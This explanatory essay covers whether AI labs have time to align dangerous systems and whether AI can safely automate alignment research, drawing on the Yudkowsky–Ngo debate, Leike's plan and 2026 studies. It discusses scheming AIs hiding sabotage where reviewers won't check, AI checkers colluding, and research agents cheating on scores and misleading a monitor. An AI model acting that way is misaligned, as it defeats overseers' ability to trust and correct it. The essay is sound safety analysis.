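The interval ends when a rival deploys a dangerous system, and nobody knows what benchmark score such a system would have. Even if we knew that score, a gap in scores would not convert neatly into time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models only 3% behind American ones, down from 9% in May. The 3% figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and it doesn't show how long the missing points take to gain. Epoch's four-month lag has the same problem. It corresponds to a gap of eight points, which Epoch says is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

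The estimated lag also depends on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and more than seven behind on its long simulated attack. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology put the same model about eight months behind across several abilities, according to Inc. Russia. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. A dangerous system would presumably need to carry out long plans without help, and the simulated attack is closer to that than most benchmarks are. The larger lag on that test is therefore mildly encouraging, although the evidence comes from a small number of tests.

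Developers can also train their models on material that resembles a public test. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason. If so, the true lag is longer than Epoch's estimate. In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that labs couldn't train on most of it. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported the change and concluded that the gap had narrowed, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Tom's Hardware concluded that the gap was growing, after finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the rebuilt index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

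Secrecy also distorts the measurements. Epoch and Raschka both compare models that people can use, but labs sometimes keep their best models private. If the leader has secretly built a dangerous system, the interval has already started and the benchmarks won't show it. The lag between public models would understate the leader's real advantage. But the next lab may also have a hidden model, so secrecy doesn't reliably make the leader safer.

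Some followers may be quick because they copy. Tom's Hardware describes distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people believe that Chinese labs have relied on it heavily, though several of the labs deny this. A developer can only distil a model that it can use. If the leader kept a dangerous system to itself, followers that rely on distillation might fall further behind, and the historical lag would underestimate the leader's head start.

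I would put more weight on the ranges than on any single estimate.

The leading lab could have almost no time if the next lab is careless, and perhaps three to nine months if the first careless rival has to wait for someone to publish a dangerous open-weight model.

### How much time would a lab need?

Whether a few months is enough depends on how much the lab has to do in them. Suppose that the leading lab becomes able to build a dangerous system while it still has alignment work to finish, and that it uses a weaker AI to speed up the work. The condition below is this reference's own illustration, not a published model, and most of the numbers that follow are invented. The lab succeeds if

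W × ((1 − f)/s + f) + R + E ≤ L + D

Here W is the remaining alignment work, measured in the months people would need to do it without AI. AI can't speed up a share f of that work, and it makes the rest s times faster. R is the number of months the lab needs to train a system using the result, and E is the number it needs to turn that system into protection from rivals. L is the interval, and D is any extra time gained by delaying the rivals.

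In this example, W = 24, f = 0.2, s = 10, R = 2, E = 3 and L = 4, which is Epoch's average open-weight lag in months. AI shortens 19.2 of the 24 months of work to 1.9 and leaves the other 4.8 unchanged, so the research takes 6.7 months. Training and protection add five months, for a total of 11.7. The lag covers only four of these, so the lab needs 7.7 months of delay.

A better research AI would not be enough for the lab to meet the deadline. Even if s were unlimited, the research would take 4.8 months and the lab would need 5.8 months of delay. The lab would miss the deadline even if it finished the research instantly, because training and protection take five months and the interval is four. The table shows the months of delay needed for other values of L and f, with everything else unchanged.

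| Share AI can't speed up (f) | L = 4 | L = 7 | L = 12 | L = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 0.4 | none | none |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.6 | none | none |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 14.2 | 11.2 | 6.2 | none |

If the interval L is two years, the top of Yudkowsky's range, the lab could succeed without any delay even if f, the share of the work AI can't speed up, were three-quarters. If L is one year, f can't be much above 0.2. If L is seven months, no value of f is low enough unless AI makes the research more than ten times faster. So people who disagree about whether AI could do the alignment research in time may be disagreeing about L, or about how much of the research is work like waiting for experiments to finish.

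The condition adds the steps together as though each had to wait for the last, but a lab could start negotiating with governments during the research, which would reduce E. Work done before the interval begins also reduces W. If the lab had already done half of the 24 months of work, it would need 4.4 months of delay instead of 7.7. However, W may be impossible to estimate in advance, and Yudkowsky would say that an AI able to do the work is itself dangerous.

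D also has to delay the rivals, because a leader that slows down alone lets them catch up, which shortens L. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei's argument that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Amodei concludes that America should make its lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. With the invented numbers above, a lead of about a year would be enough, and the figure would depend mostly on how much work remained and how quickly the lab could protect itself from rivals.

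### What could shorten the interval?

The most direct way for a rival to catch up is to steal the weights of a dangerous system. The rival then wouldn't have to train its own, so the lab's lead could shrink to the time it takes to copy the files and start using them. Training the system to refuse harmful requests would not help much, since AISI found that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training.

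Published research also helps rivals, though they don't always need it. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, on Raschka's measure, even though OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, the model that had shown what this kind of training could do. DeepSeek then published its weights and method, which helped everyone else. A lab may need to share its alignment methods so that rivals can use them, which reduces E, but sharing them shortens L if the same work also shows how to train a more capable model.

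AI that speeds up the leader's research can speed up a rival's too. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI can improve four other language models by training them further. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, compared with 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Claude Fable 5. This is only one benchmark and it covers a narrow kind of research, but on it a rival using an open-weight model would do at least as well as one using a leading lab's model.

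Suppose, in the same illustration, that a rival four months behind could use AI to do half of its catching up ten times faster, while the other half, such as long training runs, took as long as before. It would catch up in 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 months, and the leading lab would need 9.5 months of delay instead of 7.7.

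## Could an AI weak enough to be safe do the alignment research?

In the last section's illustration, the lab's chances depended largely on how much of the alignment research an AI could do. Richard Ngo proposed using AI to do alignment research as a pivotal act in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by the time anyone had to align extremely capable systems.

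### Answering questions and acting in the world

Yudkowsky thought alignment research was a worse task to give an AI than most. He thought it would take an AI so well aligned, working in such dangerous territory, that anyone who had one should use it for an easier pivotal act first. If humanity survived, which he considered unlikely, he hoped it would be by running a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems. He considered that lethally dangerous too, but thought "solve alignment for us" was worse because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

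He didn't explain in the debate why those two abilities were so bad, but a list in *AGI Ruin* suggests the reason. *AGI Ruin* counts an AI as dangerous if it could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself on them, or if it can treat people as "manipulable machinery" and has any way of exchanging messages with them. Writing AI code is a large part of the first, and modelling people is a large part of the second. An alignment researcher plausibly needs some of both, because its job is to make AI systems do what people intend. It is less clear that it needs a detailed understanding of psychology. For example, measuring how often a model lies requires knowing which of its statements are false, and that takes little insight into people.

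Ngo replied that both abilities belong to solving intellectual problems, which he distinguished from achieving outcomes in the world. Evolution shaped people in harsh surroundings that rewarded seeking power, and it optimised their brains very little for science. Neither is true of an AI that developers train on scientific problems, so he expected it to reach Einstein's level much more easily in science than in taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought people who don't know what the two tasks have in common would always overestimate how far they could develop one ability without getting the other.

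He also denied that answering questions is a separate kind of activity, since every answer has effects once somebody reads it. Ngo then proposed an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky granted that this might be a little safer, but said its operators could make it dangerous by describing the real world as the hypothetical situation, and that a single extra command could connect its plans to something that acts on them. In Soares's version of the argument, a plan that reliably forces history towards one outcome must include ways around whatever obstacles come up, so the plan itself is dangerous, whoever wrote it.

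Ngo wondered whether training could produce an AI planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

Soares asked if the two of them really disagreed about whether a system able to perform a pivotal act would, by default, use its outputs to steer the future. Ngo said this was the crux for alignment research in particular, though perhaps not for other pivotal acts. His distinction between answering and acting seems most useful when an answer is small and people can check it. It does little to protect people who have to follow a long plan they don't understand.

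### From proofs to experiments

The debaters considered several kinds of intellectual work, starting with the safest. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without becoming dangerous. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. In that case, people might save the world with a shallow system that practised on its own problems, memorised an enormous number of patterns and searched very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. A program would check the proof, so the AI wouldn't need to persuade anyone, and the theorem wouldn't be about anything on Earth. He wasn't certain that this would work, but the possibility is why he would have welcomed a pivotal act that required only proving theorems.

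An AI's work is harder to keep safe when people have to judge it. Ngo guessed that this was why Yudkowsky thought science was thornier than theorem-proving, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was one factor. A person may accept work that only looks right, whereas a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that people make predictable mistakes when they rate an AI's answers, so an AI that learned perfectly from their ratings would learn the mistakes too.

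Forming hypotheses about the world adds another danger, because the AI then has to model the world. A system that explains real observations may come to represent its operators, the computer it runs on and itself, which a theorem-prover has no need to do. Ngo thought that modelling the world was a matter of degree. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and data from a particle collider is very unlike what a person sees and hears while moving around. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only that kind of AI.

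Designing experiments is even more dangerous. To choose an experiment, an AI has to predict what each possible action would cause and pick the one whose result would best separate the competing explanations. This is planning, and an AI could use the same ability to work out how to stop its operators from switching it off. Ngo pointed out that good science needs much less influence over the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky thought the amount of influence mattered less than the underlying ability. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine isn't much different from asking them for a hundred million, because they would need nearly all of the same knowledge to make one.

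Ngo suggested limiting the AI by training it only on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might then lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month and be unable to carry out long plans. Yudkowsky would use such limits but not rely on them. He recalled that researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL to attend to about 380 tokens (short chunks of text) at a time and found that it could handle about 4,000.

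Alignment research needs experiments on other AIs, which may be as capable as the one doing the research. But an AI could do some parts of the work without running experiments, such as proving things about algorithms or looking for signs of cheating in stored records of what a model did. A lab could give the AI only these safer parts, though people would then have to do the rest. In the last section's example, a lab whose AI could speed up only half of the work needed more than 14 months of delay.

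### Shallow thinking, done very fast

In a later conversation, Ngo argued that AI would overtake the least able people at science before it reached general intelligence. He said that even those people have the general intelligence that chimpanzees lack, and that their brains are very similar to Einstein's, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of narrow AI fell in the small gap between their level and his. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit was below even the least able person. He had already conceded that an AI at about that person's level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he began to worry nearer Einstein's level. If Ngo was right, there might be a range of ability in which an AI could do real research and still be safe.

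Yudkowsky thought that inventing something like nanotechnology required abandoning the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, and even earlier questions, and finding new ways to describe the problem. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could not invent such concepts. He compared this to the steam engine, which he said engineers could not build until they had the mathematics of heat. This is a poor example, because Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the theory of such engines in 1824. The history supports Ngo's suggestion that people could build early engines without the deep principles, though he dropped it when Yudkowsky objected.

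Yudkowsky considered whether a system might do science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He couldn't rule it out, but he didn't expect GPT-4, or a GPT-5 made by enlarging GPT-3, to write correct scientific papers. The evidence since then looks somewhat better for Ngo, because in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. Yudkowsky could reply that developers have done much more than enlarge GPT-3, so today's models may no longer be shallow.

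In comments on Ngo's written summary of his views, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery. He thought it was no coincidence that only the second could be pivotal. An AI could therefore make major progress in mathematics without proving him wrong. An AI that did original alignment research for years, helped to align much stronger systems, and never became dangerous itself would be stronger evidence against his view.

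Soares closed the conversation by naming two disagreements. The first was whether a deep kind of generality exists that quickly takes AI from harmless to frightening. The second was how easily people could end the period of greatest danger with politics or harmless AI alone. He suspected that progress on the second had to wait until Ngo had thought more about AI governance strategies.

### One generation aligning the next

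Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that people should stop trying to solve the whole problem at once. His post *A minimal viable product for alignment* took its title from the business term for the simplest version of a product that is worth releasing. Humanity can solve only a tiny part of all possible problems, he argued, and a permanent solution to alignment may lie outside that part. People should therefore build an AI that is aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, and use it to align more capable systems. The plan goes roughly as follows:

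1. A lab builds AI agents about as good at alignment research as a human expert, and checks that they aren't secretly working against it.
2. The lab runs many copies, which look for ways to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. People check the results and use the good ones to train the successor.
4. The lab tests the successor, which then takes over the research and helps to align the next system.

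Yudkowsky objected that any plan to have an AI build an aligned AI faces a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the first AI would already have to be aligned. Leike's answer is to make the steps small. The first AI needs to be trustworthy only at its own level of ability, where mistakes do less harm, and it needs to align a system only slightly more capable than itself.

OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in July 2023, when Leike, now at Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever began leading a new "Superalignment" team. According to the podcast interview AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), they gave themselves four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI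 can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told the publication that people fear being "left in the dust" if they don't.

Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, gives the fullest discussion of what the plan needs in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He says it needs an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. A lab with such an AI would do at least as well as people working alone, and much faster. The three main problems he lists are that people might be unable to judge the work, the AIs might be scheming, or the lab might not give the project enough resources. He recommends starting with empirical research, where experiments show whether an idea works, and using what the AIs learn there to approach conceptual questions that no experiment can settle. He thinks "we have a real shot", with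 many ways to fail.

A human-level research AI might be passively safe if a lab ran it in isolation, but the lab will build the AI's results into a more powerful successor. A mistake or deliberate sabotage that would be harmless in the first system could be catastrophic in the third or fourth. This makes the plan awkward as a weak pivotal act, because the first AI's weakness protects people only if they can find the flaws in its work before they use it.

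Repeating the process also compounds the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 90% chance of producing a successor as well aligned as its predecessor, and that nobody can repair a failure. The chance that five steps in a row succeed is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance at each step could rise if better-aligned, more capable researchers did better work, or fall if each system were harder to understand than the last. Because the risk compounds, the plan depends on detecting failures as well as avoiding them.

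Each step also takes time. If training a system takes two months, as in the last section's example, three rounds take six months, longer than the four-month interval assumed there. Rounds the lab completes before anyone can build a dangerous system don't count against the interval, so how early the AIs become useful matters a great deal.

If alignment research is beyond both people and AI, there may be no good option. Carlsmith considered this case in an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, and thought automated researchers could still produce evidence of the danger. Ngo had similarly hoped in 2021 that AI could supply arguments or demonstrations alarming enough to make leaders slow AI down. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to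 try to align. His objection seems too strong for demonstrations. If an AI finds a way to make a deployed model help with a bombing, officials can test the method themselves without trusting the AI.

### Can people check the research?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no output of an AI can both save the world and be checked by people before they use it. If people can't perform a pivotal act now, he reasons, an AI that can must know something they don't, even if only that a certain series of actions leads to the desired result. People therefore won't be able to work out everything those actions will do from what they know. An AI whose plans they could fully follow would have to be much weaker than people in that field. He also argues that a smarter AI considers options people wouldn't think of, and that its outputs pass through a world people only partly understand before they have their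 real effects.

Leike replied in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Mathematics has clear examples. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes a moment, but recovering them from the product can take far longer. In Yudkowsky's own story about the ABC conjecture, a program can check a proof that no person could find. Yudkowsky's argument therefore can't cover every output. It works best for plans, whose value depends on what happens when people carry them out.

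Some research results are as easy to check as Leike needs. Suppose an AI claims to have found a training method that reduces how often a model lies about whether it has finished its work, from 20% of tasks to 4%. The AI may have tried hundreds of methods to find this one, but the checkers have to test only the one it found. They train the model by this method, give it 1,000 new tasks whose outcomes they already know, and count the lies. They should find about 40 if the claim is true and about 200 if the method did nothing. Chance almost never produces a gap that large.

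Now suppose the AI claims the same method will stop a far more capable successor from seizing power when it has a real opportunity. The direct test would be to give the successor that opportunity, and a failed test would be the catastrophe itself. So the checkers use weaker models or staged opportunities. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such trials is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that handled a million similar situations a day could still fail up to about 300 times a day. This bound also doesn't apply to situations unlike the trials, including a real opportunity that the system can recognise as real.

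Training has the same limitation as testing. In a discussion of his essay, Carlsmith restated a critic's view that training an AI to win human approval will work for many tasks but not for alignment. Developers can penalise bad work when they see it, but a takeover would end their control of training before they could penalise it. Carlsmith thought the objection would be fair if current methods proved inadequate for sophisticated intellectual work in general, since whatever replaced them might undermine his assumptions.

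This difficulty is smaller for research on making AI more powerful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that the results of such research eventually show up in objective measures such as revenue, or the output of chips and electricity, while alignment rests on human judgement that may be faulty. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable and try again. The commenter worries that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. If so, automated researchers would make faster progress toward dangerous systems than toward making them safe, and Leike's plan would fall further behind as its tools improved.

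People could also use AIs as checkers. Yudkowsky expects this to fail with very advanced systems, because an AI that designs something dangerous could promise a share of the gains to the AI that checks it. But the bargain he describes works only if the checker can examine the designer's reasoning and verify that the promise is binding, which he says human-level AIs can't do. His argument therefore doesn't rule out AI checkers in the first steps of Leike's plan, though they could still fail for ordinary reasons, such as two models missing the same errors.

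Leike is probably right about checking much of the everyday work, and a research programme needs no single decisive output. Yudkowsky's argument raises a harder problem at the end of each step, when somebody has to decide whether the successor is safe to run.

### Deceptive or merely wrong

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the first step of the plan as building agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirming that they aren't scheming. It defines a scheming AI as one that "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". By this definition, an AI that occasionally cheats to pass a test is misbehaving but not scheming, and an AI that honestly believes a bad result isn't scheming either.

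Reviewers would need different methods to catch a scheming AI's sabotage than to catch an honest AI's mistakes. Suppose they can check 100 randomly chosen steps in a piece of research with 1,000 steps. If a careless but honest AI made 20 scattered mistakes, the reviewers would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one, and they would then know to look further. A scheming AI could ruin the work with a single flaw in the right step, which they would have only a 10% chance of checking. If the AI could predict which steps they would check, it could put the flaw elsewhere and they would have no chance of finding it.

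Unannounced checks would help, and so would planting tasks whose answers the reviewers already know. But Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI that understands its situation can mislead people about anything it wants to hide, including how intelligent it is, by choosing what they see. If he is right, a lab can't complete the first step by watching how its agents behave, and would need some way to look inside them.

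The calculation also makes honest mistakes seem easier to catch than they are, because it assumes that they are independent. They may all come from one assumption that the reviewers share. For example, researchers might believe that a model has no harmful plan if no such plan appears in its written reasoning. An AI that learned alignment research from their papers would probably believe the same, and so would the reviewers, who could check all 1,000 steps and approve every one. Tests for scheming wouldn't reveal the problem, because the AI would be reporting what it believed. Looking inside the AI wouldn't help either if it believed the same things as everybody else.

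Outside science, people usually find mistakes like this one over time, as they use a result, see it fail, and revise it. A lab in a race may not have that time, and the mistake might first appear in a system that is already dangerous. Independent teams that start from different assumptions would provide some protection, provided they didn't all use the same AI.

For these reasons, delegating the research doesn't remove the need for people who understand it. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* was hopeful about using weak AI this way but still saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail" and thought people should do alignment research in advance. Their best argument was that working on a task is a great way to learn how to automate it.

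## How well do AI systems do alignment research now?

In 2026, AI agents became good at reducing kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure. They did much worse on open research questions, where nobody can write a test for success in advance. Leike's stepwise plan needs an AI that can do both while it is still too limited to be dangerous.

### Ten failures that come with a score

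Most of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that retrains models to make them less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree with their mistakes), less politically biased and harder to trick. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave agents a more open-ended problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face the same problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

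The most detailed study came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. The study's original title claimed that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The newer title drops that word and covers only "well-characterized" failures, which is a fairer description of these ten:

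| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that a user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
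| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source document does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure, after four other agents had surveyed the literature. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the score to a leaderboard that all five could read. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

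Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score it closed. If a model answers honestly in 40% of a benchmark's cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method has closed (85 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 75%, of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

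The researchers tried to stop the agents from gaming the scores by hiding an extra benchmark from them for each failure. Another copy of Opus 4.8 also read each method's code before it ran, to block agents from using test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. Their top methods beat the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains mostly held up on models up to 4.7 times as large and in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a lab would need several different measures of a failure before it could expect agents to fix it.

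### Comparing the agents with 28 people

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to design a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

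Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the people had to submit a method without seeing how it scored, whereas the agents could keep trying. The agents' best score is also inflated because it is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 equally good methods all deserved a score of 50, and random error had a standard deviation of 5, the highest score would be about 63 on average. Random error can't explain the whole result, since the methods also worked on benchmarks the agents never saw, but it makes the agents' lead over people look larger than it is.

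On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers' proposals averaged 20%. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The second comparison is a better measure of what the agents add, because a lab would use the best method available.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped, since the agents in both groups had read the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. The agents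 may be much better at refining known ideas than at finding new ones.

### A weaker model training a stronger one

The study also included an experiment that resembles one step of Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is the more capable model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released version of Opus 4.8.

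The experiment is encouraging for the plan, but it was a much easier test than the plan would face. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a gap well within the index's margin of error. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the Petri score, which the researchers then used to judge the result, whereas in the main experiments they had kept Petri as an independent test.

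Even if every result held up, fixing these ten failures would be a long way from aligning a more powerful system. The released Opus 4.8 still scored well below perfect after all of Anthropic's training. The researchers didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which labs now use to produce much of their models' ability. Some dangerous failures may also be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A research agent can try hundreds of fixes when each takes 30 minutes to train, but far fewer when testing each one takes days.

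Agents may also cheat to get a better score. An AI monitor and a second review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. However, the monitor worked partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their cheating there. The monitor was also another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have missed whatever the agents would overlook.

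### Research without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, rented processors for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

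One question was about how well people can control the personas that language models adopt, a subject close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The reviewers rejected the papers on both questions, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only a few times, to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

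Their research judgement was much weaker. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after a quick test on small or artificial data, and ended with a weak one. The agent working on the second question tried a few possible signals, found nothing useful, and concluded that there was nothing to find. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

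The agents could have noticed these problems. They sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes between failing to find a solution and mistakenly believing you have found one. A lab that knows it has no solution also knows it shouldn't build the next system, but a lab that wrongly thinks it has one will go ahead. The two rejected papers are failures of the first kind, because everyone who read them could tell they were bad. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. But if AI learns to write convincing papers before it learns to choose good experiments,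 its failures will become harder to spot.

This test was small, covering only two research questions. The reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, and three of them were co-authors of the evaluation. Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem was not unique to Claude. Newer models may do better. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5, but a program can check the answers on such tests.

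### How much faster is AI research going?

The labs' own figures show that AI now does a large amount of their research work, but they don't directly measure how much faster the research is going. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. But over the previous six months, a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI reported all of these figures itself and used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

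Counting agents' hours is a poor way to measure progress, because an agent that spends ten hours on a pointless experiment adds ten hours to the total. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but the company acknowledged that its computing power had grown considerably too. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, rates tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but does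 none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the index on its own records, including Slack messages, so these figures are also self-reported.

Some of the labs' other figures are weaker. Anthropic reported that its models chose a better next research step than a person 64% of the time, but Tom's Hardware points out that the company deliberately picked 129 moments when the person's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also admitted that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the real gain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and noted how hard it is to get accurate answers to staff surveys.

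The best evidence on speed is an outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview its staff. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's finding also surprised some forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

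Outsiders can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the redactions, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

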